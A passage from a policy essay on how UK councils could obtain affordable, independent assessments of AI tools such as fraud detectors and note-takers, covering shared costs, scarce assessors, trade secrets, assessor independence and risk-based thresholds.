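The most common objection, and a serious one, is that small buyers cannot afford any of this. If an outside assessment costs £30,000 (an invented figure) and the software costs £48,000 a year, as Magic Notes did for North Northamptonshire, few councils will pay for the assessment. Shared among 50 councils, it would cost £600 each. Dutch universities already share reference assessments of Copilot in this way. Sharing also takes the choice of assessor away from the supplier, though the customers will still want to start using the software.

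If councils share an independent assessment, somebody has to organise it, and the first council to buy a new product has nobody to share with. That council could ask the supplier to pay into a fund that another body controls. If that fails and the tool could stop people's benefits, the council may have to wait until it can afford a proper check, which is part of the cost of the software.

There may also be too few assessors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist organisations that assess the most advanced AI probably have only a few hundred full-time staff between them. The UK government reports that assurance firms, particularly small ones, struggle to find people who understand both the technology and the law, and mostly train their own staff. If every council demanded a full outside assessment of every product, many of those assessments would probably be quick and poor.

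A council can check a fraud-detection tool without an expert on the most advanced models. A statistician and an experienced benefits officer could do most of the work listed in the table. Scarce specialists should spend their time on questions nobody else can answer.

Suppliers will object that outside assessors could leak their trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues point to how companies considering a merger handle this risk. A few named people examine sensitive documents in a controlled setting and stay out of decisions where what they learned could give them a conflict of interest. An AI assessor could similarly work at the supplier's office or on a monitored laptop, under a contract with penalties for leaks. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tried technology that lets an assessor test a model while protecting both the model and the tests, but so far only on small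 systems not in commercial use.

For a fraud-detection tool, an assessor can avoid much of the secrecy problem by running claims through the software without seeing the code. This will not explain why the tool makes a mistake, and it can miss errors that the test cases do not trigger. If a supplier refuses even this test, the council should not accept the supplier's assurance instead. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors can. The South Wales Police case gives British public bodies a legal reason to be just as firm about discrimination.

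Assessors' dependence on repeat business is harder to deal with, because they depend on more than money. Assessors of the most advanced AI models often need the developer's cooperation to see the next one, so even a charity that takes no fee may hesitate to publish something embarrassing, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. A right of access written into the customers' contracts would help, since the supplier could not withdraw it after a bad report. The customers could also appoint an assessor for a non-renewable term. Because an assessor that expects no further work might take less care, they could pay someone else to repeat a few of its tests.

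### How much independence for which system?

Requiring full independence for every purchase would waste money. IEEE sorts software into four levels by how bad an error could be and how likely the circumstances that lead to it are. At the highest level, where people could die or suffer serious financial or social loss, it expects checkers to have all three kinds of independence. One level down, it accepts checkers who report to the company in charge of development, provided they have their own staff and a separate budget. NASA requires independent checks for human spaceflight, for projects that cost more than $1 billion, and for some cheaper projects with important payloads. If a project that needs these checks gets no central funding, it must pay for them itself or obtain a formal waiver.

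For councils, a tool's use is a better threshold than its price, because a cheap tool can do a lot of damage to one family. If staff use an AI tool to summarise their own planning meetings, the supplier's description and a short trial are probably enough, since the people in the room can correct the summary. An AI note-taker in social care needs more, because the resident may never see the record. A sensible minimum would be a shared outside test of accuracy and a local check of whether social workers correct the drafts. The fraud-detection tool needs everything in the table, and an assessor that neither the supplier nor the team buying the tool has chosen.

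The level of independence required should not depend on a risk rating written by the supplier or an eager customer, because an optimistic answer can then remove the outside check, as in Canada. A council could instead rely on plain facts about the tool, and require an outside check whenever its output can affect someone's money, home, care or liberty and that person might not find out about a mistake. A supplier could still argue about whether its product fits that description, but it would have to do so in front of people who know how late rent money affects a family.
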